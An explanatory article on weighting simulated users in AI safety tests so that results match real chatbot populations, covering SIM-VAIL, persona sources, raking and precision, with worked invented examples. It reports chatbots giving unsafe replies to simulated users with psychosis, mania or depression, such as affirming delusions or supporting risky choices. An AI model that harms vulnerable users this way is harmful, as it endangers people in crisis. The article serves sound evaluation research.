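# Weighting simulated users to match real populations in AI safety evaluations

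## How persona-based safety tests work and why their users are unrepresentative

People bring AI chatbots homework, billing complaints, frightening symptoms, and plans to stop taking medication. A chatbot can reply safely to one person and badly to the next, so developers and outside researchers want to test it with many kinds of user. Recruiting those users is slow and expensive, and sometimes it would be unethical, as with asking people in the middle of a psychotic episode to test whether a chatbot feeds their delusions. Researchers therefore have a second language model (the kind of text-generating AI system that chatbots run on) play the user. They give it a persona, a written description of a fictitious or real person. The model playing that persona in conversation with the system under test is called a simulated user.

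The result of such a test is usually an average, such as a mean risk score or the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave an unsafe reply. This average can't be read as a rate among real users, because the test's designers chose how many personas of each type to include, and they rarely based that choice on a count of who uses the chatbot. Survey researchers have dealt with unrepresentative samples for decades, mostly by giving some respondents more weight than others. Whether weighting also works for simulated users depends on what is wrong with them, and a close look at a single test shows most of the problems.

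### One test, step by step

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test of chatbots in mental-health conversations. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to the University of Oxford.

Three psychiatrists wrote the personas, combining five psychological vulnerabilities with six intents to make 30 profiles. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which is a fear of abandonment with a constant need for reassurance. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, approve or help plan something risky, give reassurance that makes avoidance easier, become an exclusive confidant, agree that the symptoms are nothing, or admire the suffering or the manic high.

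Each profile became a written instruction to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One has the model act as a depressed user who passes off serious distress as ordinary stress and keeps inviting the chatbot to agree that no help is needed. The instructions ruled out direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so that any harm would come from the chatbot's own conduct. While playing a patient, the model also had to plan messages likely to draw out a safety failure.

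The simulated user and the tested chatbot then converse without human help for up to ten turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply. The conversation ends early if the model playing the user classifies the chatbot as having failed. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, all since replaced by newer models. They ran each of the 30 profiles with each chatbot three times, because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run. This produced 810 conversations, with a median length of eight turns.

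A third model, the judge (Claude Opus 4.5), read each transcript and scored it from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of them about mental health. The researchers rely mostly on one scale, "concerning behavior", and average its scores over whichever conversations they want to compare.

Other recent tests use the same loop with different settings. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests chatbots that act as companions, generates 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, and has the judge model label each dialogue safe or unsafe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20 turns. It counts a chatbot as having recognized a user's risk if the chatbot did so in at least 60% of the turns where risk was present, and gives a lower mark if the chatbot missed a turn about suicidal planning or action. Because the settings differ, failure rates from these tests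 can't be compared with one another.

The choice of model to play the user also affects how the simulated user behaves. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tried seven models and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because it seldom refused to stay in role or broke off to recommend a helpline. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) had five experts rate six candidate models for realism, then used the top-rated one with every chatbot tested. Early simulated users in *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, wrote in tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told the model to match the persona's style and to end the conversation when it stopped being useful.

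### Which profiles drew the worst replies, and how good the judge was

In SIM-VAIL, risk depended heavily on the simulated user's profile. Scores for concerning behavior were highest when the user had psychosis or mania, lower for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. Among intents, glorifying extreme states, relying on the chatbot emotionally and seeking help with risky actions drew the worst replies, while seeking reassurance drew the mildest. Condition and intent also interacted. Simulated users with OCD generally got fairly safe replies, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or get help with something risky. As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the same six intents with a psychologically healthy adult persona, and the scores dropped significantly.

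Scores also varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean, 1.02 on the 10-point scale, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 was worst. Because Anthropic models had both played the users and done the judging, the researchers retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's mean rose to 1.9. That is still well below GPT-5's 3.02, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers retested only Sonnet 4.5. The increase also shows how much a chatbot's score can depend on which models play the users and do the judging.

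These results depend on the judge model, which the researchers checked in several ways. A second judge from a different company, GPT-5.2, produced risk scores that correlated with the first judge's at 0.91. The researchers also recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. These ratings correlated with the automated scores at only 0.49, but two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at just 0.41, so the judge's scores matched a doctor's about as well as doctors' scores matched each other. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the paper scored a third of the full conversations and came closer to the judge, with an agreement coefficient of 0.73. These checks make the ordering of profiles fairly believable, but they give less reason to trust the exact level of any score, which matters for estimating a population rate.

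Some judge models do less well. VERA-MH's developers at the company Spring Health compared an early judge with licensed clinicians. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two gave matching marks in only 41% to 60% of cases, depending on what they were marking, and that the judge was more lenient.

### Why the average is not a rate for real users

Each SIM-VAIL profile supplies 27 of the 810 conversations, so each of the five vulnerabilities accounts for a fifth of the total. Among real users, depression is far more common than psychosis, and most people have neither, yet healthy users appear only in the separate control runs. If the psychiatrists had written six more psychosis profiles, the overall mean would have gone up, and six more OCD profiles would have brought it down, without any change in the chatbots' behavior.

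Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the profiles as a way to stress-test chatbots and say the simulated users are not calibrated copies of real patients. They also say that the results reveal a "risk floor", and that even a modest floor is consequential when millions of people bring their troubles to chatbots. The test shows that these kinds of failures exist and which profiles bring them out. But it can't set a floor for how often real users encounter them, because real users may be healthier than the personas and are mostly not trying to make the chatbot fail.

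In survey research terms, the target population is the set of real people, or real conversations, that a result is supposed to describe. A cell is a group that shares a combination of attributes, such as women under 30 in one region. A weight is how much one case counts in an average; in SIM-VAIL every conversation has the same weight. Poststratification means calculating the result for each cell, then averaging the cells, weighting each by its share of the target population. If women under 30 in one region are 4% of a chatbot's users, their cell counts for 4% of the average, however many such personas the test included.

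Composition error arises when the mix of personas differs from the target population. Response error arises when the personas in a cell behave differently from the real people in that cell, and reweighting the cells does not remove it.

SIM-VAIL has the first kind of error because of its equal fifths, and very probably the second because of the instruction to provoke failures. VERA-MH, in the version that Belli and colleagues describe, has a more awkward form of composition error. It uses ten personas, with suicide risk ranging from none to acute, and runs five conversations with each. The reported figures are shares of all the conversations pooled, so they depend on how many personas the clinicians placed at each level of risk. The developers also deliberately left out young people because judging safety for them raises so many special issues. Weighting can't correct that omission, because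 the test has no results for young people to weight.

Equal weights can also change which product looks best. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated users bring tasks to 20 recent models and ranked the models by their average score across five equally weighted domains: health, coding, mathematics, finance and customer service. The benchmark tests task performance, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same. Google's Gemini 3.8 ranked eighth on the average, but first in customer service, with 94 points out of 100, and close to the bottom in health, with 46. A company choosing a customer-service assistant by the average would pass over the model that scored best in customer service.

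Persona studies often don't specify whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published in leading AI and language-processing venues between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 27 (43%) targeted a "general population" without defining it further, and 41 (65%) never discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative. Artificial settings unlike real chatbot use appeared in 38 (60%), such as giving the model only a statement of someone's political views. About half of the studies mentioned no demographic attributes. Among the rest, gender was the most common attribute, appearing in 25 studies, while disability appeared in five.

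The review covers persona research in general. Much of it concerns personalization, and some of it gives the persona to the model under test rather than to a simulated user, so the percentages don't apply directly to safety tests. The review also excluded preprints, where much safety testing first appears. Still, poststratification requires a target population, and the reviewed papers often didn't name one.

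### Where personas come from

The skew in a set of personas depends a lot on who or what wrote them. Clinicians write about the cases that worry them. This is a good way to find failures, but it produces a set full of severe and unusual users, with very few who want ordinary help, such as with a recipe.

A second approach is to sample personas from census data, so that ages, sexes and regions appear in realistic proportions. But a census records little of what seems to drive risk in a test like SIM-VAIL, such as a person's state of mind or reason for opening the chatbot. Census tables also tend to count people by one attribute at a time, such as income or health insurance, and often don't show how many people have each combination. A designer who draws the attributes separately can end up with implausible personas, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford insurance.

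The third and cheapest approach is to have a language model invent the people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a model wrote only a one-line persona to suit each scenario, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes for a conversation about managing the disease. When a model has to invent a whole person, it draws on a narrow range of types. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a person to fit each one. The people GPT-4o invented were 99% white, 85% agnostic and about 0.1% conservative. The skew also depended on the model. From the same questionnaires, GPT-3.5 produced 91% women and GPT-4o produced 26%.

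Amidei and colleagues also altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, which in this questionnaire has more to do with hostility and impulsiveness than with psychosis. The share of non-binary people among the personas GPT-4o invented rose from 29% to 89%. So a tester who asks a model for a more troubled user may also get a demographically different one, and then can't tell which change affected the chatbot's response. Both GPT models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

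Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a language model writes more of each persona. They first drew 1,000 personas per state from the US Census Bureau's joint figures for age, sex, race and state, without using a language model. They then made three richer versions. In the first, a model filled in facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. In the second, it added open-ended traits such as political affiliation and leisure interests. In the third, it wrote a free-form description of the person. Using six open models, they generated around a million personas in total, and had language models answer survey questions and vote as each one. The study did not include conversations with a chatbot.

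The plain census personas came closest to real election results, and each added layer of model-written detail pushed the simulated vote further to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free-form personas and answered for them, the Democrats won every US state in the simulated 2024 election. The drift also appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the models' training data. It persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them, so it was not a quirk of one model's answers. Yi-34B, a model outside the main six, was an exception and leaned strongly to the right.

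A likely reason is that the descriptions became more positive as the models wrote more, with plenty of "love", "proud", "family" and "community" and very little about hardship. This could be a more serious problem for a safety test than for an election forecast, because a population without hardship contains few of the people whom a chatbot is most likely to harm. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test that, but it follows from what they found.

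### A persona for everyone on Earth

The most ambitious attempt at a representative mix of personas is MatrAIx, a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes each person with up to 1,290 attributes, from age and region to hobbies and risk tolerance. For synthetic records, attributes are drawn one at a time, each depending on those already drawn. For example, education depends on age, and skill in English depends on first language and region. Fixed rules remove contradictions. This method avoids many of the impossible people that would result from drawing each attribute independently. But it captures only the connections that some source reports, and no source exists for most pairs of attributes.

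The public release contains about one million personas. Some 400,000 are synthetic, and 599,847 derive from material about real people, including 323,438 Wikipedia biographies and 113,120 responses to a survey of software developers. Li, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that these sources don't represent the world's population. To compensate, they chose the synthetic personas so that the whole set would approximate world figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. This match, which they call best-effort, covers only four of 1,290 attributes, each considered separately. Even if the set matches the world on those four, almost a third of its personas are based on people notable enough to have a Wikipedia biography.

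The researchers also tested whether the personas follow their descriptions. In 366 of 400 trials, the simulated user showed the assigned trait, such as politeness or a taste for jargon, or its opposite where the description called for that. This is good evidence that the instructions work, but it doesn't show whether real people who fit those descriptions would act the same way. Li, Hao and colleagues say that a group of their personas is not a probability sample of any real population and that claims about people need checking with people. Such checks matter because the results can depend heavily on which language model plays the personas. When three models played identical sets of personas looking at a product page, the share choosing the paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on the model. Composition error can't explain this spread because the mix of personas was the same each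 time.

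## Choosing the population and the rate to estimate

Poststratification starts from a list of population shares, so evaluators first have to choose a population and decide what the average should count. These are judgments, and they can change the result more than the choice of weighting method does.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 simulated users, who hold one conversation each. The company wants to estimate the unsafe-reply rate, the share of conversations in which the judge model scores at least one of the chatbot's replies as unsafe. The simulated users are divided into four cells by age and by whether they are distressed. The figures in the table are invented.

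| Cell | Personas | Unsafe-reply rate | Share of real users | Share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 30, not distressed | 300 | 1% | 36% | 31.6% |
| B: under 30, distressed | 300 | 8% | 4% | 10.5% |
| C: 30 or over, not distressed | 200 | 1% | 57% | 50.0% |
| D: 30 or over, distressed | 200 | 5% | 3% | 7.9% |

The last column assumes that a distressed user holds three times as many conversations as any other user. This triples the user shares of B and D to 12 and 9. Dividing all four numbers by their new total of 114 converts them back to percentages.

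In the test, 39 of the 1,000 conversations contain an unsafe reply, 34 of them with distressed personas, so the raw average is 3.9%. But distressed personas make up half of the test, while distressed people make up only 7% of users. Counting each cell at its share of users gives

(0.36 × 1%) + (0.04 × 8%) + (0.57 × 1%) + (0.03 × 5%) = 1.40%.

Weighting each cell by its share of conversations gives 2.05%. The example also assumes, for now, that the personas in each cell draw unsafe replies exactly as often as the real people in that cell would, so the whole gap between 3.9% and 1.40% is composition error.

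### All adults, AI users or the users of one product

People who never use a chatbot have no conversations to score. An estimate of how many people in a country receive unsafe replies should count them as zeros, but an average over users should describe only users, who differ a good deal from the public. In a February survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026) breaks the figure down by age: 66% of adults under 30, 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and over. The share of people under 30 is therefore about a third larger among users than among all adults, while the share of people 65 and over is less than half as large.

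Researchers can easily weight to the wrong group because the easiest totals to find come from a census and describe everyone. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) measured the effect this mistake can have, using a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou estimated the number of AI users at each combination of age and education by multiplying the number of adults in Census Bureau data by an estimated rate of AI use. Zou fitted these rates so that the totals agreed with Pew's published rates for age and education.

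When Zou weighted the answers to match AI users, 58% used ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25% used Gemini. Weighting to the general adult population instead changed these figures to 52% and 31%. Across four estimates (these two, Claude's share and the share of people worried about their data), the average shift was 3.6 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 points when the sample was left unweighted. If the AI-user estimates are about right, weighting to the wrong population was much worse than not weighting at all.

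Weighting to the wrong target also reduced precision. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, fell from about 1,800 to about 620. Only 72 respondents were 65 or over, so matching all adults probably meant counting each of them many times. These results come from survey answers about products, and the size of the shift would be different for unsafe replies. But the same thing would happen in a persona test if an attribute that affects safety also affected who uses the chatbot.

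AI users in general may still be the wrong population for testing one product. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 and 1% of those 65 and over use Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters. The figures for Microsoft's Copilot are 17% and 10%. A set of personas weighted to match one product's users would need quite different weights to match the other's.

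A survey of American adults also misses many of the people who use a global product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. That count, like Pew's, excludes users under 18. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), however, reports on a survey of people aged 12 to 21 about mental-health advice. If teenagers can use a chatbot, they belong in both the persona set and the population totals.

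The totals also go out of date. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot as of August 2024, and 51% said they used one in June 2026, though the question changed slightly between the two surveys.

### What people use chatbots for

In SIM-VAIL, how badly the chatbot replied depended heavily on what the simulated user wanted from it, so a tester would want to know how many real users want each thing. Surveys give rough figures. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 10% of all adults, or about a fifth of those who use chatbots, say they get emotional support from them. The share falls to 2% among adults 65 and over. A poll by the health-policy organization KFF (2026) found that 16% of adults had turned to AI chatbots for information about their mental health in the past year. The Pew and KFF figures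 can both be right, because someone who looks up the side effects of an antidepressant may not be looking for emotional support. A tester who writes personas "seeking mental-health help" has to decide which of these groups the personas represent.

Developers can count from their own records, but they usually count messages or conversations rather than users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while self-expression made up a relatively small share. A fifth of users could still sometimes seek emotional support, since the same people also ask for recipes and help with emails.

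OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides regularly updated figures of this kind, with some large gaps. The figures exclude accounts managed by employers and schools. The age breakdown includes only users who told ChatGPT their age, and OpenAI guesses gender from first names because it doesn't collect gender data. The breakdowns by age and topic are shares of messages, so a tester can't use them directly as shares of users.

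Sampling is harder for outside researchers, who have no list of chatbot users to draw from. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) therefore recruited AI users through Reddit and professional networks, and 79.5% of its sample used AI chat every day, compared with about half of chatbot users in Pew's survey.

### Counting distressed users

There are usable counts of people by age and education, at least for the United States. Distress matters more in the example, and probably in reality, but there is no reliable count of how many users of any particular chatbot are distressed.

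The largest survey to connect depression with AI use covered 20,847 US adults in spring 2025. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. Among people who used AI daily, 32.0% reached that score, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. The participants had opted in to an internet panel, so people who avoid such panels are missing, and they reported their use of "artificial intelligence" rather than of a named product. The survey can't show whether AI use worsens mood or low mood leads people to use AI, but weighting doesn't depend on which is true.

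Official statistics come close to what a tester needs but don't provide it. A March 2026 survey of about 136,000 households, described in U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), produced tables on mental health. U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) draws on the same survey, which asked about AI tasks at work. Combining the two would describe distress among people who use AI at work, but would provide little information about who talks to companion chatbots. A June 2025 wave asked whether anyone in the household had used AI, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, so the distressed person and the AI user may be different people.

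A developer can look for signs of distress in what people write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates also leave out people who are unwell but write nothing that reveals it.

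There may be many such people. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues asked 766 ChatGPT users to complete a depression questionnaire and share their past conversations. The researchers tried to predict from the conversations who had scored 10 or more. Their best attempt reached 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At its default setting, it caught about half of the people with high scores, and only a third of the people it flagged had high scores.

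About a quarter of users could count as "distressed" by the questionnaire in Sehgal and colleagues' sample, or well under 1% by OpenAI's signs of an emergency. In the example, with the unsafe-reply rates and the balance between B and D held fixed, the user-weighted rate is 1.01% if 0.2% of users are distressed and 2.43% if 25% are. That range is probably somewhat too wide, because a looser definition would bring in milder cases, whose unsafe-reply rate would presumably be lower than 8% or 5%. The definition used to write the distressed personas therefore has to match the definition used to count distressed people, because a persona in acute crisis can't represent everyone with a score of 10.

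### Users, conversations and severity

The example's 1.40% is the chance of an unsafe reply if you pick a user at random and then pick one of that user's conversations at random. The 2.05% is the chance if you pick a conversation at random from all of them, so people who use the chatbot a lot count for more. A company estimating how many conversations its human reviewers will have to handle needs the rate per conversation. The rate per user is better for comparing how the chatbot treats people, because someone who visits once a month counts as much as someone who visits hourly.

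Both figures differ from the share of users who ever receive an unsafe reply, though "1.40% of users" could easily be misread that way. Suppose undistressed users hold ten conversations a month and distressed users thirty, and that each conversation independently has its cell's risk of an unsafe reply. About 15% of users would then get at least one unsafe reply in a month, including 92% of cell B. Real failures probably cluster in the same people, which would lower those figures. To find out by how much, a tester would need to follow users over time rather than simulate a single conversation per persona.

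The example assumes that distressed users talk three times as much as others to make the arithmetic easy to see, but the best available evidence doesn't support that assumption. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, the 195 people with high depression scores held 46,490 conversations, about 238 each, while the other 571 averaged 246. If both groups held the same number of conversations per person, the example's rate per conversation would be 1.40%, the same as its rate per user.

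Mental-health conversations made up 5.7% of the total for people with high scores and 3.1% for the others, so a rate calculated only over mental-health conversations should give depressed users extra weight, though less than double per person. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and the questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the histories went back much further. The result could easily differ for psychosis or mania, or on a companionship app.

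OpenAI reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, which shows how much the choice of unit can matter in real data. The rate per message is presumably lower because people who show these signs also send many ordinary messages.

A plain rate also treats all unsafe replies alike, whether the chatbot gave careless advice about savings or encouraged someone to stop taking lithium. One remedy is to weight replies by severity. If the company decided that an unsafe reply to a distressed user was five times as bad as one to anybody else, the example's user-weighted figure would rise from 1.40 to 3.28 per 100 conversations. The factor of five is a value judgment, and the result is no longer a percentage.

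Averaging a severity score, as SIM-VAIL does with its 10-point scale, has a related drawback. A mean of 3 could come from a chatbot that scores 3 in every conversation, or from one that scores a perfect 1 in seven out of nine conversations and a catastrophic 10 in the other two. It is safer to also report the share of conversations above a stated severity.

### Whether to average at all

A small vulnerable group can have very little effect on a population mean. Suppose an update to the example's chatbot halves the unsafe-reply rate in cells A and C but raises it from 8% to 12% in cell B. The population rate falls from 1.40% to about 1.10%, so a company looking only at that rate would ship the update.

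Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, give some evidence of how much the groups may differ. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into general questions about health and personal finance, with no details about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of imaginary clients at three levels of vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and isolation. A judge model then scored each reply from 1 to 7, once as advice to a generic user and once as advice to the client in a given profile.

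The replies scored about 5 ("safe") when judged for a generic user. When judged for highly vulnerable people, they scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") across all three models and both subjects. For people of medium vulnerability, the health advice scored about a point lower than for a generic user, while the financial advice scored roughly the same. For the least vulnerable, scores stayed at 5 or rose toward 6.

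A second experiment tested whether the problem goes away when users explain their situation. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the person to each question and collected new replies. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without the profile. Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant and adding the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention produced no significant difference in scores, partly because the two lists largely overlapped.

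The size of these gaps is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge model against human experts, and a judge given details of someone's debts and illness may score almost any advice lower. They also used only three profiles per level for each topic and say that these don't represent real users. Their direction is believable, since advice to take up a hard exercise program is worse for a person with a heart condition.

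Much of what the first experiment found is also a scoring problem. The reply stayed the same and only the judge's information changed, so a test whose judge ignores the user's circumstances misses the difference even before scores are averaged. Averaging can then hide any difference that remains. If one user in twenty were highly vulnerable and scored 3, and everyone else scored 5, the mean would be 4.9.

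Kempermann and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of vulnerability, which is compatible with also reporting a population rate. The 8% in cell B describes how the chatbot treats distressed young people, and it would be just as alarming if they were 1% of users. The population rate describes how much unsafe behavior the chatbot's users encounter overall. A company needs that rate to compare two versions for the same users or to estimate how many incidents to expect.

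Group rates alone can mislead about which group accounts for most unsafe replies. In the example, users who are not distressed have a rate of only 1%, but they account for two-thirds of the overall 1.40% because there are so many of them. If distressed users held three times as many conversations, they would account for 60% of unsafe conversations. A company that wants to know where a new safeguard would prevent the most failures would need the cell rates, the population shares and a decision about the unit.

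Some tests don't require averaging results across users. If a company decides that its chatbot must never explain how to carry out a suicide, one failure means the model needs more work, however rare the persona that triggered it. OpenAI uses deliberately hard cases in its evaluations for a similar reason. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the behavior it wanted, and it cautions that error rates on such cases don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning wouldn't give the share of all users who show such signs and receive a noncompliant response, because the test cases were chosen for being likely to go wrong.

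Evaluators who publish a population rate should also publish the rate for each cell, the number of personas in each cell, and the source of the population shares. Readers who have better data on how common distress is, or whose product is used mostly by teenagers, can then recalculate the average without rerunning the test.

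## Weighting personas to population totals

The company in the example got 1.40% by averaging four cell rates. It can get the same figure by weighting each conversation, and then reuse the weights for any other outcome the judge model scores. In cell weighting, a conversation's weight is its cell's share of the target population divided by that cell's share of the personas.

Undistressed users under 30 (cell A) make up 36% of users and 30% of the personas, so each of their conversations gets a weight of 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. The weight is 0.04 / 0.30 = 0.133 for distressed users under 30 (B), 0.57 / 0.20 = 2.85 for undistressed users aged 30 or over (C), and 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15 for distressed users aged 30 or over (D). The test produced 39 unsafe conversations: 3 in A, 24 in B, 2 in C and 10 in D. Their weights add up to 3.6 + 3.2 + 5.7 + 1.5 = 14, so the weighted unsafe rate is 14 / 1,000 =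 1.40%.

Two conversations in C account for 5.7 of that 14. One more unsafe reply in C would have raised the estimate to almost 1.7%, while one more in B would have raised it by about 0.01 percentage points.

### Raking, when only the totals are available

Cell weighting requires the population share of every cell, so the company would have to know what share of its users are both under 30 and distressed. It is more likely to know from one source that 40% are under 30 and from another that 7% are distressed. Raking needs only these separate totals. It scales the weights in each age group to match the age totals, then does the same for distress. Because the distress step can change the age totals, raking repeats the adjustments until all the totals match.

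In the example, 60% of the personas are under 30, so the first step multiplies their weights by 40/60 and the older personas' weights by 60/40. After this step, half of the weighted panel is still distressed, so the second step multiplies the distressed personas' weights by 7/50 and everyone else's by 93/50. The table shows each cell's percentage of the weighted panel at each stage.

| Cell | Before raking | After matching age | After matching distress | True share of users |
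|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 30, not distressed | 30 | 20 | 37.2 | 36 |
| B: under 30, distressed | 30 | 20 | 2.8 | 4 |
| C: 30 or over, not distressed | 20 | 30 | 55.8 | 57 |
| D: 30 or over, distressed | 20 | 30 | 4.2 | 3 |

The age totals are still correct after the distress step because distressed personas are exactly half of each age group, so raking stops after one round. It usually takes more. If the company had written 200 personas for A and 400 for B, the distress step would have lowered the under-30 share to 31.9%, and a second round would have brought it back to 39.9%. A worked example in *Auxiliary information* (2018) takes seven iterations for a table with only two rows and three columns.

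Both totals are now right, but cell B has 2.8% of the weight instead of its true 4%, and the estimated unsafe-reply rate is 1.36% instead of 1.40%. More rounds wouldn't help, because raking multiplies the weights of whole groups at a time, which leaves the association between attributes as it was in the panel. In *Bayes-raking*, Si and Zhou (2019) describe this property in terms of cross-product ratios. In the example, the ratio compares the odds of distress in the two age groups. Among real users, the odds are 4 to 36 for the young and 3 to 57 for everyone else, so they are 2.1 times as high for the young. Among the personas, the odds are the same in both age groups before and after raking.

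This is a bigger worry for personas than for people. In a survey with random sampling, the association between age and distress in the sample is a noisy estimate of the association in the population. In a persona panel, it depends on how many personas of each kind the designers chose to write. The company wrote equal numbers of each kind, which implies that young people are no more prone to distress than older people, though nobody there decided that.

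The error in the example is small because age makes little difference to the rate once distress is accounted for. With 40% of users under 30 and 7% distressed, the rate must fall between 1.28% (no distressed user is young) and 1.49% (all of them are). If distress added the same number of percentage points to the rate in both age groups, raking would be exactly right regardless of the overlap between youth and distress. But if the chatbot failed distressed young users 30% of the time rather than 8%, the true rate would be 2.28%, and raking would give 1.98%.

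Pollsters ran into this problem in 2016, when state polls in the Upper Midwest missed Donald Trump's win. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) cites earlier evaluations that blamed part of the error on weighting that ignored how education, race and region combine. Voting had shifted among white voters without a college degree, particularly in the Midwest, in a way that separate totals for the three attributes couldn't capture.

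Because raking preserves associations, the company can also take the association between age and distress from another source. Suppose a health survey finds that the odds of distress are 2.1 times as high among younger adults as among older ones. If the company rakes the survey's table of age by distress, instead of its own panel's, to the totals of 40% and 7%, cell B gets its correct 4%, even if the survey found far more distress overall. The company can then use the resulting shares for cell weighting. This works only if age and distress are related in the same way among the chatbot's users as among the people surveyed, but that is a weaker assumption than no relation at all.

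Raking's main advantage is that the totals can come from different sources. For example, Zou also estimated how AI users are spread across industries from employment figures and a separate survey of generative-AI use, then raked the employed respondents to that estimate. Raking also suits small panels because each adjustment draws on a whole category, such as everyone under 30. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting, notes that raking avoids overfitting to small cells.

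Neither method corrects for an attribute missing from the totals. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that raking fails if its variables don't fully explain who got into the sample. Weighting SIM-VAIL's personas by age and sex, for example, would leave most of their skew in place.

### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting usually makes results less precise, because a few heavily weighted conversations have a large influence on them. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If the weights are equal, the result is the actual number of conversations. In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,066, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,066, or about 484. The company's 1,000 conversations therefore give about the same precision as 484 equally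 weighted ones.

Nearly all of the loss comes from cell C, where 200 personas represent 57% of users. If the company ran another 400 conversations in that cell, bringing the total to 1,400, the effective sample size would rise to about 1,017.

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide. Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, note that variable weights don't always make an estimate less stable. The effect depends on how the weights relate to the outcome. In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the 1.40% is 0.46 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 660 users would give. This is better than the 484 from Kish's formula because the panel's extra personas are in the distressed cells, where the chatbot's behavior varies most.

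Personas can also provide less information than the formula implies. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) described each of 500 simulated survey respondents by four demographic attributes. Many descriptions coincided, leaving only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and repeated answers to the same prompt were nearly identical. Confidence intervals that accounted for this repetition were wider, by a median factor of 2.27, than intervals that treated all the answers as independent. A ten-turn conversation has more room to vary than a survey answer, but a tester who runs the same 30 personas many times should still calculate uncertainty across personas as well as across conversations.

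### Empty cells and extreme weights

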